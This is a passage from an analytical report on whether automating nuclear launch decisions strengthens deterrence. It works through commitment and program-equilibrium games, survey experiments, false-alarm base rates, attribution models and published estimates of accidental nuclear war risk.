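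Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that such games also have an equilibrium in which the players randomise, and that it preserves most of the value of commitment. With the numbers above and Red's threshold at 20 percent, Blue builds the machine 96 percent of the time. Red never attacks when its spies report a machine, and attacks about 11 percent of the time when they report none. Blue's average loss is 1.05, barely more than under perfect observation. The result suggests that small observation errors do little harm, but it requires Red to attack just often enough to keep Blue indifferent between building the machine and not building it. It does not apply to a machine that Red cannot observe at all.

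The obvious real case is the Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, which had a fixed rule for passing on launch authority. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that someone had to activate the system first, that its radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, and that launch authority went to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. The system may still be active in some form.

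Moscow did not announce Perimeter, and Western readers learned of it only in the 1990s. The system addressed the risk that leaders who wanted to retaliate would be dead or unable to send the order. Katz's reasoning assumed an owner who would rather not retaliate. Under that assumption, a secret system should be worthless as a deterrent, like the doomsday machine in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, which the Soviet leader installs before telling anyone. The chance of retaliation is the chance that someone is willing multiplied by the chance that the order gets through. If, for illustration, there is a 50 percent chance that someone is willing and a surprise attack leaves a 30 percent chance of getting the order out, the chance of retaliation is 15 percent. Raising the chance of getting the order out to 90 percent raises the chance of retaliation to 45 percent.

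An owner who wants to retaliate has a reason to build such a system even in secret, so an attacker could suspect it exists even without evidence. This reasoning does not apply to a machine meant to overcome its owner's reluctance to retaliate. Perimeter was not built for that purpose, since a person in the bunker still had to decide.

A state that wanted to advertise an automatic launcher would have trouble proving it had one. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz write that states are highly unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it, and that they may bluff to get the benefit without the risk. Schwartz and Horowitz say an adversary could still be persuaded by intercepted communications, a leader's public statements, desperate stakes, or an autocrat's known distrust of the army. None of these would show that the machine would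 fire.

### When both sides commit at once

In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel wins only if the other driver has not just done the same. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, quote Schelling's example of two people bargaining by post. Each signs a letter committing to a final offer, the letters cross, and both are stuck with incompatible positions. Crawford (1982) and Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) analysed such incompatible commitments. Baliga and Sjöström build on both in a game where neither side has private information but each is unsure whether its attempt to commit will succeed.

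In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, Blue and Red dispute a territory worth 1. A compromise gives each side 0.5, and a war leaves each with 0.2. A side that has committed demands 0.8, and an uncommitted opponent accepts the remaining 0.2 because it is no worse than war. If both sides have committed, they go to war and each ends up with 0.2.

Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. Suppose Red is trying to commit, and Blue is deciding whether to try as well. If Red succeeds, Blue gets 0.2 whatever it does. If Red fails, a successful commitment raises Blue's share from 0.5 to 0.8. Before subtracting the cost of the attempt, Blue therefore expects to gain 0.3*q*(1 − *q*) by trying, or 0.075 when *q* is one half. Blue gains even more from trying if Red does not try. So if an attempt costs less than 0.075, both sides try, and they go to war one time in four. Each side's expected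 payoff is then 0.425 minus the cost, compared with 0.5 if neither had tried. Baliga and Sjöström report the general result that if the cost of committing is low enough, there is only one equilibrium, and it carries a positive probability of war.

More reliable commitments narrow the range of costs at which both sides try to commit, but make a fight more likely when both do. At *q* = 0.9, both sides try only if the cost is below 0.027, and they then fight 81 percent of the time. At costs between 0.027 and 0.27, the game is chicken again, and each side wants to commit only if the other does not. In that range, a side that could see the other's attempt before making its own would back off. Software that a state can switch on quietly and cheaply looks more like the first case, in which both sides try.

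People have collided this way without machines. Baliga and Sjöström cite the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s, where Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts to stake their claims. Local commanders clashed, and neither government felt able to back down, although neither had wanted a war.

A state may find it hard to know whether its own commitment still holds. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, starts from the game of chicken and adds a cyber capability for disabling missiles before launch, which one or both players may have. If Red had secretly disabled Blue's machine, Blue would stand firm, relying on a threat that Red no longer feared.

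### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's source code before acting. Suppose Blue and Red play the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report once, and both submit the same program, which holds fire if the other program is identical to it and strikes otherwise. Both hold fire and get 3. If Red submits any other program, Blue's program strikes and Red gets at most 2. The same holds for Blue, so neither can gain by switching. Holding fire is therefore an equilibrium, whereas the only equilibrium of the ordinary one-shot game is mutual attack.

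Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a general version, the commitment folk theorem, in 2010. Roughly, if two players can make their commitments depend on each other's, they can support any outcome that gives each at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. These outcomes include peace but also some very lopsided settlements, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over another.

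Tennenholtz's program is fragile, because one extra space in Red's code would make it fire. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust one in 2019. It holds fire with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the simulated move. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, until one simulation holds fire and the rest copy it. The program behaves like tit-for-tat, except that it responds to the move the opponent is about to make instead of its last one.

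Armed forces are a long way from meeting these conditions. Each would have to share its launch program's code and prove that the program was running and that nobody could replace or override it in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even a treaty that only banned automated launch would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify. Full access to the code would also not show whether the sensors were reliable. Blue could approve every line of Red's program and still be attacked because Red's radar misread a flock of birds.

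### Surveys of British MPs and the public

Schwartz and Horowitz directly tested whether automation makes a threat more credible by asking British respondents to imagine that Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, a computer launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

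The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, with about 400 reading each version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher, than those who read about the ordinary threat. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. The second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The effect on credibility persisted, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

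In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions in random order. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both, yet were nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a shift of ten or eleven MPs. This result is hard to explain with the threshold model, under which a threat works better only if retaliation becomes more likely or more painful. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters. The sample is small, so the difference could also be due to chance.

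*Out of the Loop*, a preprint posted by the same two researchers in May 2025, is an earlier version of the 2026 article. It describes the same three samples, dates and scenario, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The preprint also gives full results for a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing the line, making the nuclear threat explicit shifted the MPs' answers by 0.39 points, and automating it shifted them by a further 0.18, about half as much.

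Every respondent who read about the automated system also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was switched on. The surveys therefore avoid the difficulty that Katz and Bagwell identified, and measure how people might react to an automated threat they believe is real. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the effect of doubt to future research.

### Experiments with real delegation

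In laboratory experiments, people hand real decisions to a machine, though only small sums of money are at stake. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. People bargained more fairly when they acted through an agent they had programmed. In a game where a group loses money unless its members' combined contributions reach a target, groups succeeded significantly more often when members chose or programmed an agent to play for them. Han and colleagues interpret delegation as a commitment, because a player who has handed over the game cannot react in anger halfway through. Even when players could revise their programs between games, they kept aiming for the target, and a bad first round seemed to affect them less.

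These results support Schelling's idea that people can bind themselves through a machine, but the players were committing to cooperate rather than threatening anyone with ruin. The review also reports that people cheated more when an agent could do it for them, and preferred designs that left the cheating implicit. They cooperated less with machines than with other people and tended to exploit machines they expected to be cooperative. In the group game, earnings were very unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather have played for themselves. Political leaders may well feel the same about nuclear weapons, which gives an adversary one more reason to doubt a leader who claims to have handed control of them to a machine.

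## What do false alarms do to deterrence by automatic retaliation?

An automatic launcher can respond only to what its sensors report, and they may report an attack that isn't happening. *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling's 1960 essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argues that decisions, not accidents, cause wars, so the remedy includes constraining decisions as well as preventing accidents. A machine that fires on a warning removes the decision that would otherwise come between an accident and a war, because whoever wrote its rule has already decided how it will respond to every alarm.

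### One threshold and two kinds of error

A warning system scores how closely its readings resemble an attack and raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold. Sunlight on clouds sometimes scores high, and a real missile sometimes scores low. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more missed detections. No threshold can eliminate both errors as long as some harmless events score higher than some real attacks.

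The table shows this for an illustrative sensor. Its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, with the attack curve centred about six standard deviations above the quiet-hours curve. The chance of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 100,000.

| False alarms per quiet hour | Attacks missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4% | 49% |
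| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 90% |

When attacks are rare enough, most alarms are false even if the sensor seldom errs. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. For example, a sensor might catch 99 percent of attacks and give a false alarm in one of every 10,000 hours without an attack. If there are ten attacks on average in a million hours, or about 114 years, the sensor catches 9.9 of them and raises about 100 false alarms, so only 9 percent of its alarms are real. This illustrative rate of one attack every eleven years is high. At one attack in a million hours, about 1 percent of alarms would be real.

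Accuracy is a misleading measure for the same reason. This sensor is right in 99.99 percent of hours, but one that always reported "no attack" would be right in 99.999 percent. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Prove It Before You Use It* that a long run of correct "no attack" reports can convince operators that a system is more accurate than it is.

A crisis changes the chance that an alarm is real. If the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000 per hour, 91 percent of alarms are real. But sensors also have more aircraft and missile tests to misread in a crisis, and if false alarms become ten times as common, the share drops to 50 percent. An officer on duty knows that there is a crisis, but a fixed rule accounts for it only if the designers supply an estimate of the chance of attack, and they have almost no data for one.

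### A game in which both sides automate

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that in each crisis there is a 20 percent chance that Red doubts Blue's threat and Blue loses something worth 10 as a result. Blue then loses 2 per crisis on average. An automatic launcher removes this loss by making the threat credible, but it also has a chance *f* per crisis of starting a war by mistake, in which each side loses 1,000. Blue gains from the launcher if 1,000*f* is less than 2, meaning *f* is below 0.002, and Red faces the same choice.

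If both sides automate, either machine can start the war, so each side bears a risk of about 2*f* and still saves only 2. Both are better off than they would be without machines only if *f* is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and 0.002, each side automates and both end up worse off. With *f* at 0.0015, the average losses per crisis are as follows, with Blue's first:

| | Red does not automate | Red automates |
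|---|---|---|
| Blue does not automate | 2, 2 | 3.5, 1.5 |
| Blue automates | 1.5, 3.5 | 3, 3 |

Blue and Red each lose 0.5 less by automating, whatever the other does. Both therefore automate and lose 3, whereas they would lose 2 if neither automated, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Doubling *f* can turn mutual automation from a benefit into a harm. When *f* is 0.0009, mutual automation cuts each side's loss from 2 to 1.8, but when *f* is 0.0018, it raises the loss to 3.6. Nobody has measured *f* for any real system. To show with 95 percent confidence that *f* is below 0.001, a state would need about 3,000 crises without a mistaken launch.

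The conclusion also depends on two assumptions about the world without machines. The first is that human staffs make no mistakes, but they do, so *f* should be the machine's added risk. If officers would start a mistaken war in one crisis out of 1,000, a machine with an error rate of 0.0015 adds only 0.0005, and both sides gain by automating. The second is that Red gets nothing from Blue's loss. If each side gains the 10 that the other loses, their gains and losses already cancel out on average. Automating on both sides then saves nothing, and any *f* above zero leaves both worse off, although each still wants a machine as long as *f* is below 0.002.

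### When the defender does not know who attacked

In that game, Red is the only suspect. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender who faces several potential attackers. They are thinking mainly of cyberattacks, and quote William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address" but a computer virus generally does not.

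At most one attacker at a time gets the chance to strike. The defender then sees a signal, which can raise a false alarm, miss a real attack, or point to the wrong attacker (misidentification). Striking gains an attacker *x*, which only it knows, and it loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains *y* by hitting the guilty party and loses 1 − *y* by hitting an innocent one, so it retaliates only when the probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is one quarter, the defender must be more than 75 percent sure.

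An attacker strikes if *x* is greater than the amount by which striking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. With a single attacker and a machine that retaliates after every alarm, that amount is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A machine that catches 90 percent of attacks but also fires in 30 percent of cases without an attack deters no better than one that catches 60 percent and never fires by mistake. False alarms as rare as those in the table barely change this difference, and they weaken deterrence mainly by making a human defender doubt the alarm. An automatic launcher fires on every alarm, so it keeps the deterrent effect but also fires on the false ones.

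One attacker's aggression encourages others to attack. If Russia attacks more often, the defender becomes more suspicious of Russia after every alarm and less suspicious of everyone else. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more too. Some states deliberately shift suspicion onto others. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

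Baliga and his co-authors find that reducing false alarms always reduces attacks. Better detection also reduces them if the defender correctly identifies the newly detected attackers or if its ability to identify attackers stays the same. But missing an attack completely can be better than detecting it and suspecting the wrong party, so detecting more attacks can encourage them if the newly detected ones are especially hard to attribute.

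In an example with invented numbers, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates when it is at least 75 percent sure who attacked. An Israeli attack goes unnoticed one time in three and otherwise looks Israeli. A Saudi attack is equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or look Saudi. Israel takes four fifths of its chances to attack and Saudi Arabia takes half, so an attack that looks Israeli has a 76 percent chance of being Israeli, and Iran retaliates.

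Suppose Iran's sensors improve and catch every Israeli attack, but the third they used to miss look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is then only 38 percent likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which starts to attack at every chance. This lowers the probability that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli to 62 percent, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel also attacks at every chance. That probability then rises to 67 percent, so deterrence collapses completely only if Iran's standard of proof lies between 67 and 76 percent. If Iran acted at 60 percent, it would keep retaliating against Israel.

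When identification does not change, the defender's confidence depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. Better detection therefore adds almost nothing if a warning sensor already catches 99 percent of attacks. For the sensor with one false alarm in 10,000 hours, perfect detection would leave the share of alarms that are real at 9 percent, while halving the false alarms would raise it to about 17 percent.

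The model also applies to automation because it covers a defender who can commit to a rule in advance. Such a defender faces fewer attacks from everyone, but under the best rule it does not retaliate more often after every signal. In one example, a defender without commitment retaliates half the time after either an intermediate or a strong signal. With commitment, it ignores the intermediate signal and retaliates three quarters of the time after the strong one. The intermediate signal is equally likely with or without an attack, so retaliating after it does not deter anyone. Restraint also has a more general rationale, since the more attacks a rule deters, the larger the share of the remaining alarms that are false.

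In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky advise retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it is not. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga says that a third party could exploit a promise to retaliate at any sign of a Chinese attack by faking one. The 2018 working-paper version of *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* includes such provocateurs, who gain when the defender hits someone else. With two potential attackers, both attack more often when the provocateur is more motivated.

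The game ends once the defender has retaliated, so an innocent victim never hits back. The game therefore omits the worst consequence of a mistake by automated forces, which is the cycle of retaliation that follows.

### Can an error rate serve as a bargaining tool?

In brinkmanship models, states bargain by creating a shared risk of disaster. A leader cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a border dispute, but can take a step that might start one. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, a study of the Cuban missile crisis, describe brinkmanship as a probabilistic threat. The state gives up control over the outcome but has to keep control over its probability.

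Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 10, and a war would cost each of them 1,000. A state would accept a risk of war of up to 10/(10 + 1,000), or about 1 percent, if it were certain to win the prize otherwise. Now suppose they compete in rounds. In each round, either side may quit and lose the prize, and if both hold on, there is a small chance of war. In one equilibrium, each side quits at random, just often enough to leave the other indifferent between quitting and holding on.

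If the risk of war is 1 in 1,000 per round, each side has about a 9 percent chance of quitting each round. The contest lasts about six rounds on average, and the chance that it ends in war is about 0.5 percent. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 per round, each side has only a 1 percent chance of quitting each round, and the contest lasts about fifty rounds. The chance of war is still about 0.5 percent, because both sides hold on for longer when each round is safer. Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, used the phrase "neutrality of escalation", and this contest shows one way the risk per round can cancel out. The result depends on both sides quitting at random. As in chicken, there are other equilibria in which one side gives way at once and no risk arises.

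The risk of a false alarm can pressure Red to back down only if backing down ends the danger. A launcher that runs all year doesn't meet this condition, because a faulty chip can set it off whether or not Red has backed down. A launcher that Blue switches on only during a crisis comes closer. So does one that misreads Red's military activity, since Red can lower the risk by sending fewer aircraft.

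That last case resembles the political scientist Robert Powell's 2015 model, in which using more military force raises the risk of nuclear war. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the side that cares more about the outcome. A launcher that mistook conventional fighting for a nuclear attack would make each extra unit of force riskier. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) finds that the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation may call for either more or less spending on conventional forces.

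Blue, which runs the same risk as Red, also has to know how large that risk is. If the launcher's chance of a mistake is 1 in 1,000 per day, Red reaches its limit of 1 percent after ten days. If it is 1 in 100,000, Red can wait nearly three years. If it is 1 in 20, the risk on the first day already exceeds what either side would accept. Blue can choose when to switch the machine on, but it can't control the probability of a mistake if nobody has measured the error rate.

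Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, concludes that the risks rule out any likely bargaining benefit, though he concedes that arguments in this field, including his own, are mostly deductive. As a counterargument, he says that when the danger is outside both leaders' control, the crisis is less a test of their will, and they may lose less prestige by stepping back. The political scientist Rose McDermott and her co-authors stress that leaders' emotions already bring chance into nuclear bargaining. Automating the launch would remove that source of chance from the decision to fire, but not from the decision to switch the machine on.

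### Why better sensors may not solve the problem

Better sensors allow fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks, but governments also change their behaviour when sensors improve, so better engineering alone may not solve the problem.

A better sensor may not reduce false alarms, because the government using it can move the alarm threshold. Suppose a new sensor could catch 99 percent of attacks with one false alarm in a million hours instead of one in 10,000. A government that fears a missed attack more than a false alarm could keep the old false-alarm rate and cut missed attacks from 1 percent to 0.04 percent. It could also use the improvement to raise the alarm sooner, on less evidence.

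Better sensors can also lead both sides to automate when they otherwise would not. In the delegation game, if *f* is 0.003, neither side automates, and each loses 2 per crisis. If better sensors halve *f* to 0.0015, both automate, and each loses 3. Both sides are better off than at the start only if *f* falls below 0.001, less than a third of its original value.

A third effect appears in an example from Baliga and colleagues with one attacker, North Korea, and one defender, the United States. An ambiguous alarm sounds three quarters of the time when North Korea attacks and a quarter of the time when it doesn't. North Korea gains one third as much from an attack as it loses from retaliation, and the United States is willing to retaliate if it is at least 50 percent sure that North Korea attacked. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time and the United States retaliates after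 two thirds of the alarms.

American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses and that appears in a quarter of all attacks. An alarm without the code is now weaker evidence of an attack, because a real attack might have contained it. The United States answers only a third of those alarms, and North Korea attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter, even though the United States has strictly better information than before.

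A machine could avoid this if nobody adjusted its rule. If it kept retaliating after two thirds of the ambiguous alarms and also retaliated after every alarm containing the code, an attack would raise the chance of retaliation by 42 percentage points. North Korea's gain from attacking is worth only a 33-point increase in that chance, so it would stop attacking. But every remaining alarm would then be false, and the machine would hit an innocent North Korea in one quiet period out of six. American officials would have good reason to reset the rule, and North Korea could expect them to.

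Another approach is to reduce the harm from a missed or doubted warning, so that a government can set a high threshold with its existing sensors. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survive a first strike. They favour a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, under which the president could answer a warning by ordering a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. Waiting for more evidence, even until the weapons land, reduces both kinds of error. They acknowledge that an enemy might feed convincing false signals into several systems and then cut communications before the president could cancel the order.

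## How likely is a false alarm to start a nuclear war under a fixed launch rule?

The delegation game used an invented number for *f*, the chance of a mistaken launch. Since the 1980s a few researchers have tried to estimate the real chance for the American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear forces. Their models follow the steps the US military uses to check a warning, and most of their data are the military's released counts of alarms from 1977 to 1984.

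### The three conferences

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, describes how the United States assesses a missile warning. Satellites look for the heat of a burning rocket motor, and minutes later ground radars look for the missile itself. The data go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, which shares its analysis with three other command posts. When there are signs of a launch, the duty officers at the four posts hold a missile display conference to work out what the sensors have picked up. If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, he convenes a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and starts preliminary steps to protect the forces. If the threat persists,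 a missile attack conference brings in the president, who decides whether to launch.

Few alarms reach the later stages of review. In 1979, the United States held 1,544 routine display conferences, on matters such as harmless infrared readings and sensor changes, and another 78 on possible threats to North America. It held only two threat assessment conferences that year and, as far as the public knows, has never held a missile attack conference.

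On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip in a NORAD communications device began randomly inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw two submarine-launched missiles on its screen, and more eighteen seconds later. Its bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes all four command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The duty officer at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference to close the incident. The conference triggered its own checklist, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

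*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives times for these steps. A land-based Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive. The satellites need about 2 minutes to report it, the radars confirm it 3 to 7 minutes later, and carrying out a launch order takes at least 3 minutes. That leaves the president 17 to 21 minutes. A missile from a submarine 1,000 miles offshore would arrive in about 12 minutes and leave the president 3 minutes at most. If the launch order takes 6 minutes, which Marsh thought more realistic, the president has no time. This interval between the warning and the last moment a response can be ordered is the decision time.

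A launch rule sets how much evidence has to arrive before the decision time starts. Launch on warning requires a report from either satellites or radars, while launch under attack requires both. Waiting for the second report filters out most false alarms but leaves less time to decide. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) assumes that an American president facing land-based missiles most likely has about 20 minutes to decide under launch on warning and 15 under launch under attack. For submarine missiles, the most likely times are about 3 minutes and zero.

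### Alarms that outlast the decision time

An alarm becomes dangerous if nobody has explained it by the time a decision is due. Barrett and colleagues, following earlier models, treat alarms as random events that occur at a steady average rate. The time needed to resolve each one is also random, with a mean of *y* minutes. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after a decision time of *w* minutes is

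exp(−*w*/*y*)

which is 2.718 raised to the power −*w*/*y*. Multiplying this by the number of alarms expected in a crisis gives the expected number of unresolved alarms, *N*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−*N*).

Suppose there are 150 alarms a year, a crisis lasts 30 days, and an alarm takes 2 minutes to resolve on average. About 12.3 alarms will occur during the crisis. With a decision time of 5 minutes, each alarm has an 8.2 percent chance of lasting longer than that, so *N* is about 1 and the chance of at least one unresolved alarm is 64 percent. With 10 minutes, the chance falls to 8 percent. The next table gives the results for slower checks.

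| Decision time | Mean resolution 2 minutes | Mean resolution 3.5 minutes | Mean resolution 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 64% | 95% | over 99% |
| 10 minutes | 8% | 51% | 90% |
| 20 minutes | 0.06% | 4% | 36% |

These figures cover one side only. If the other side has the same number of alarms and the same procedures, the chance that at least one side has an unresolved alarm is 87 percent in the 5-minute case with 2-minute checks and 15 percent in the 10-minute case.

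The exponential distribution is a convenient assumption, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that it rests more on mathematical reasoning than on data. It implies that an alarm that has already lasted five minutes is as likely to clear in the next minute as one that has just begun. Real alarms are probably a mixture of easy cases, which a phone call settles, and a few that take much longer. Suppose that 5 percent of alarms take 20 minutes on average and the rest take about 1, so that the overall mean is still 2 minutes. The chance of an unresolved alarm in the same illustrative crisis is then 44 percent with a 5-minute decision time and 31 percent with 10 minutes. Doubling the decision time therefore cuts the risk by less than a third, compared with a factor of eight under the exponential assumption.

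### Sennott and Crissey's waiting line

The mathematician Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey published one of the early models in 1984. According to Marsh, they used a computer simulation and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to study how more false alarms raise the probability of accidental war. The simulated state retaliated automatically if it had not resolved an alarm by the time it had to launch its missiles or risk losing them.

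In a chapter of *Breakthrough* (Gromyko and Hellman, 1988), a book by Soviet and Western scholars, Sennott modeled alarms as customers in a queue and the command system as a single server that handles them one at a time. If a second alarm arrives while the first is still being handled, the two may seem to confirm each other. Sennott counted 1,152 display conferences about possible threats between 1977 and 1984, or 144 a year, and assumed that each took 3.5 minutes. The expected number of overlaps a year is 144 × 144 × 3.5 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.14, which is one overlap about every seven years. The alarm rate is squared in this calculation, so doubling it makes overlaps four times as common.

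The same method gives the chance that the two-sensor check fails, which happens when a false radar alarm arrives while a false satellite alarm is unresolved. If each type of sensor produces 100 false alarms a year, the check fails about once every 15 years.

The mean resolution time of 3.5 minutes is a weak input. Sennott had reports that alarms usually took at least one minute to resolve and that at least one had lasted six, and she took the midpoint, which isn't an average. The six-minute case was probably the alert of 9 November 1979, when someone fed simulated attack data into NORAD's live system, since Alan Borning's chapter in the same book gives that alert the same length. It was among the most serious alarms on record, so the typical conference may well have been much shorter. Sennott says that other values between one and six minutes leave her general conclusions unchanged. This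 is true of overlaps, because their frequency rises only in proportion to the resolution time, but the frequency of unresolved alarms is far more sensitive to it, as the table shows. Barrett and colleagues nevertheless adopted 3.5 minutes as the most likely mean, with limits of one and six.

### Marsh's reply

Marsh objected that Sennott and Crissey had counted every display conference about a possible threat as a false alarm. NORAD uses the term only for a display that shows missiles heading for territory the United States defends when there are none. By that standard, Marsh counted only the six threat assessment conferences, two each in 1978, 1979 and 1980. She averaged them to one a year, although her data cover seven years.

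Under launch on warning, a false alarm from a single family of sensors could then start an accidental war, with an expected wait of at least one year. Marsh calls this a lower bound because the alarm would have to last long enough to persuade a president to act on weak evidence. Under launch under attack, two false alarms would have to overlap long enough for the launch order to go out. Marsh allows the second alarm up to 27 minutes after the first. At one alarm a year, the chance that the next one arrives that soon is 27/525,600, or about 0.00005, so the expected wait is about 19,500 years. For submarine missiles, with a 9-minute window, the expected wait is 58,400 years. She concludes that the United States would probably never launch by accident under this rule if the alarm rate stayed the same.

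Sennott's estimate of 15 years and Marsh's of 19,500 come from almost the same formula. If Sennott's sensors each produced one false alarm a year instead of 100, her estimate would be about 150,000 years. Marsh's would be about two years with 100 alarms a year instead of one. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore comes from what counts as a false alarm.

Marsh considers only peacetime, and for that case her count is the better one. Most display conferences concern events that look nothing like an attack on the United States once an officer has called the sensor site. Two overlapping conferences would not be convincing unless they also matched on where the missiles came from and where they would land. Sennott and Crissey, however, counted only the conferences that NORAD itself had classed as possible threats, not the thousands it labelled routine.

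Marsh's 19,500 years is probably too long, though, because it assumes that the two alarms are independent, and some faults lie in the computers that handle data from every sensor. The test data of November 1979 simulated a mass raid, so one mistake produced a complete picture of an attack. In June 1980, direct access to the sensors protected the United States, because officers could see that they were blank.

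In a crisis, the count that Sennott and Crissey used makes more sense. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear command analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. Severe tension would count as a positive sign from strategic intelligence, leaving only one more to be met. NORAD was also worried enough about sabotage to treat an unexplained sensor failure in a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. An ordinary alarm that nobody could explain might then reach the president, and there were between 43 and 255 such alarms a year.

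Marsh's other objection was that Sennott and Crissey left people out, since officers check the data at every step and only the president can order a launch. This accurately describes the American system, and the officers' behaviour in June 1980 supports it. Sennott and Crissey therefore estimated the risk of a system in which a timer replaces the president, rather than the risk of the system that existed. That is a reasonable thing to estimate when studying an automatic launch rule. Marsh's own timings also suggest that a president could add little when a submarine missile is 12 minutes away.

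### A 50 percent chance in a long crisis

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the sequence from warning to launch during a crisis rather than in peacetime. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real one unless they adopted launch on warning, and cited evidence that both superpowers expected to adopt it in a serious crisis. Given that rule and NORAD's data, they estimated that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

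This number, often the most alarming in the literature, applies only to a long crisis in which both sides have switched to launch on warning. It also doesn't account for whether a leader would fire, so it isn't the probability of a nuclear war. With one such crisis every fifty years, the risk of war is about 1 percent a year if leaders always fire and about 0.5 percent if they fire half the time.

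An estimate near 50 percent is also sensitive to the assumed mean resolution time. In the illustrative table, with a decision time of 10 minutes, a mean resolution time of 2 minutes gives 8 percent, 3.5 minutes gives 51 percent, and 6 minutes gives 90 percent.

### Barrett's fault tree

Barrett and colleagues wanted an annual probability, so they also had to estimate how often crises happen and how often leaders would believe an alarm. They used a fault tree, an engineering diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In the diagram, an AND gate means that all the conditions below it must hold, and an OR gate means that at least one must.

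The top event in the fault tree is a launch by the United States or Russia in response to a mistaken warning. It can follow from a false alarm that reaches the level of a threat assessment conference, a display-level alarm that outlasts the decision time during a crisis, or a nuclear terrorist attack that resembles an attack by the other state. In each case the alarm must also reach the president, and the president must decide to launch. An OR gate adds the rates of the events that pass through it, and an AND gate multiplies a rate by the probability of the further condition.

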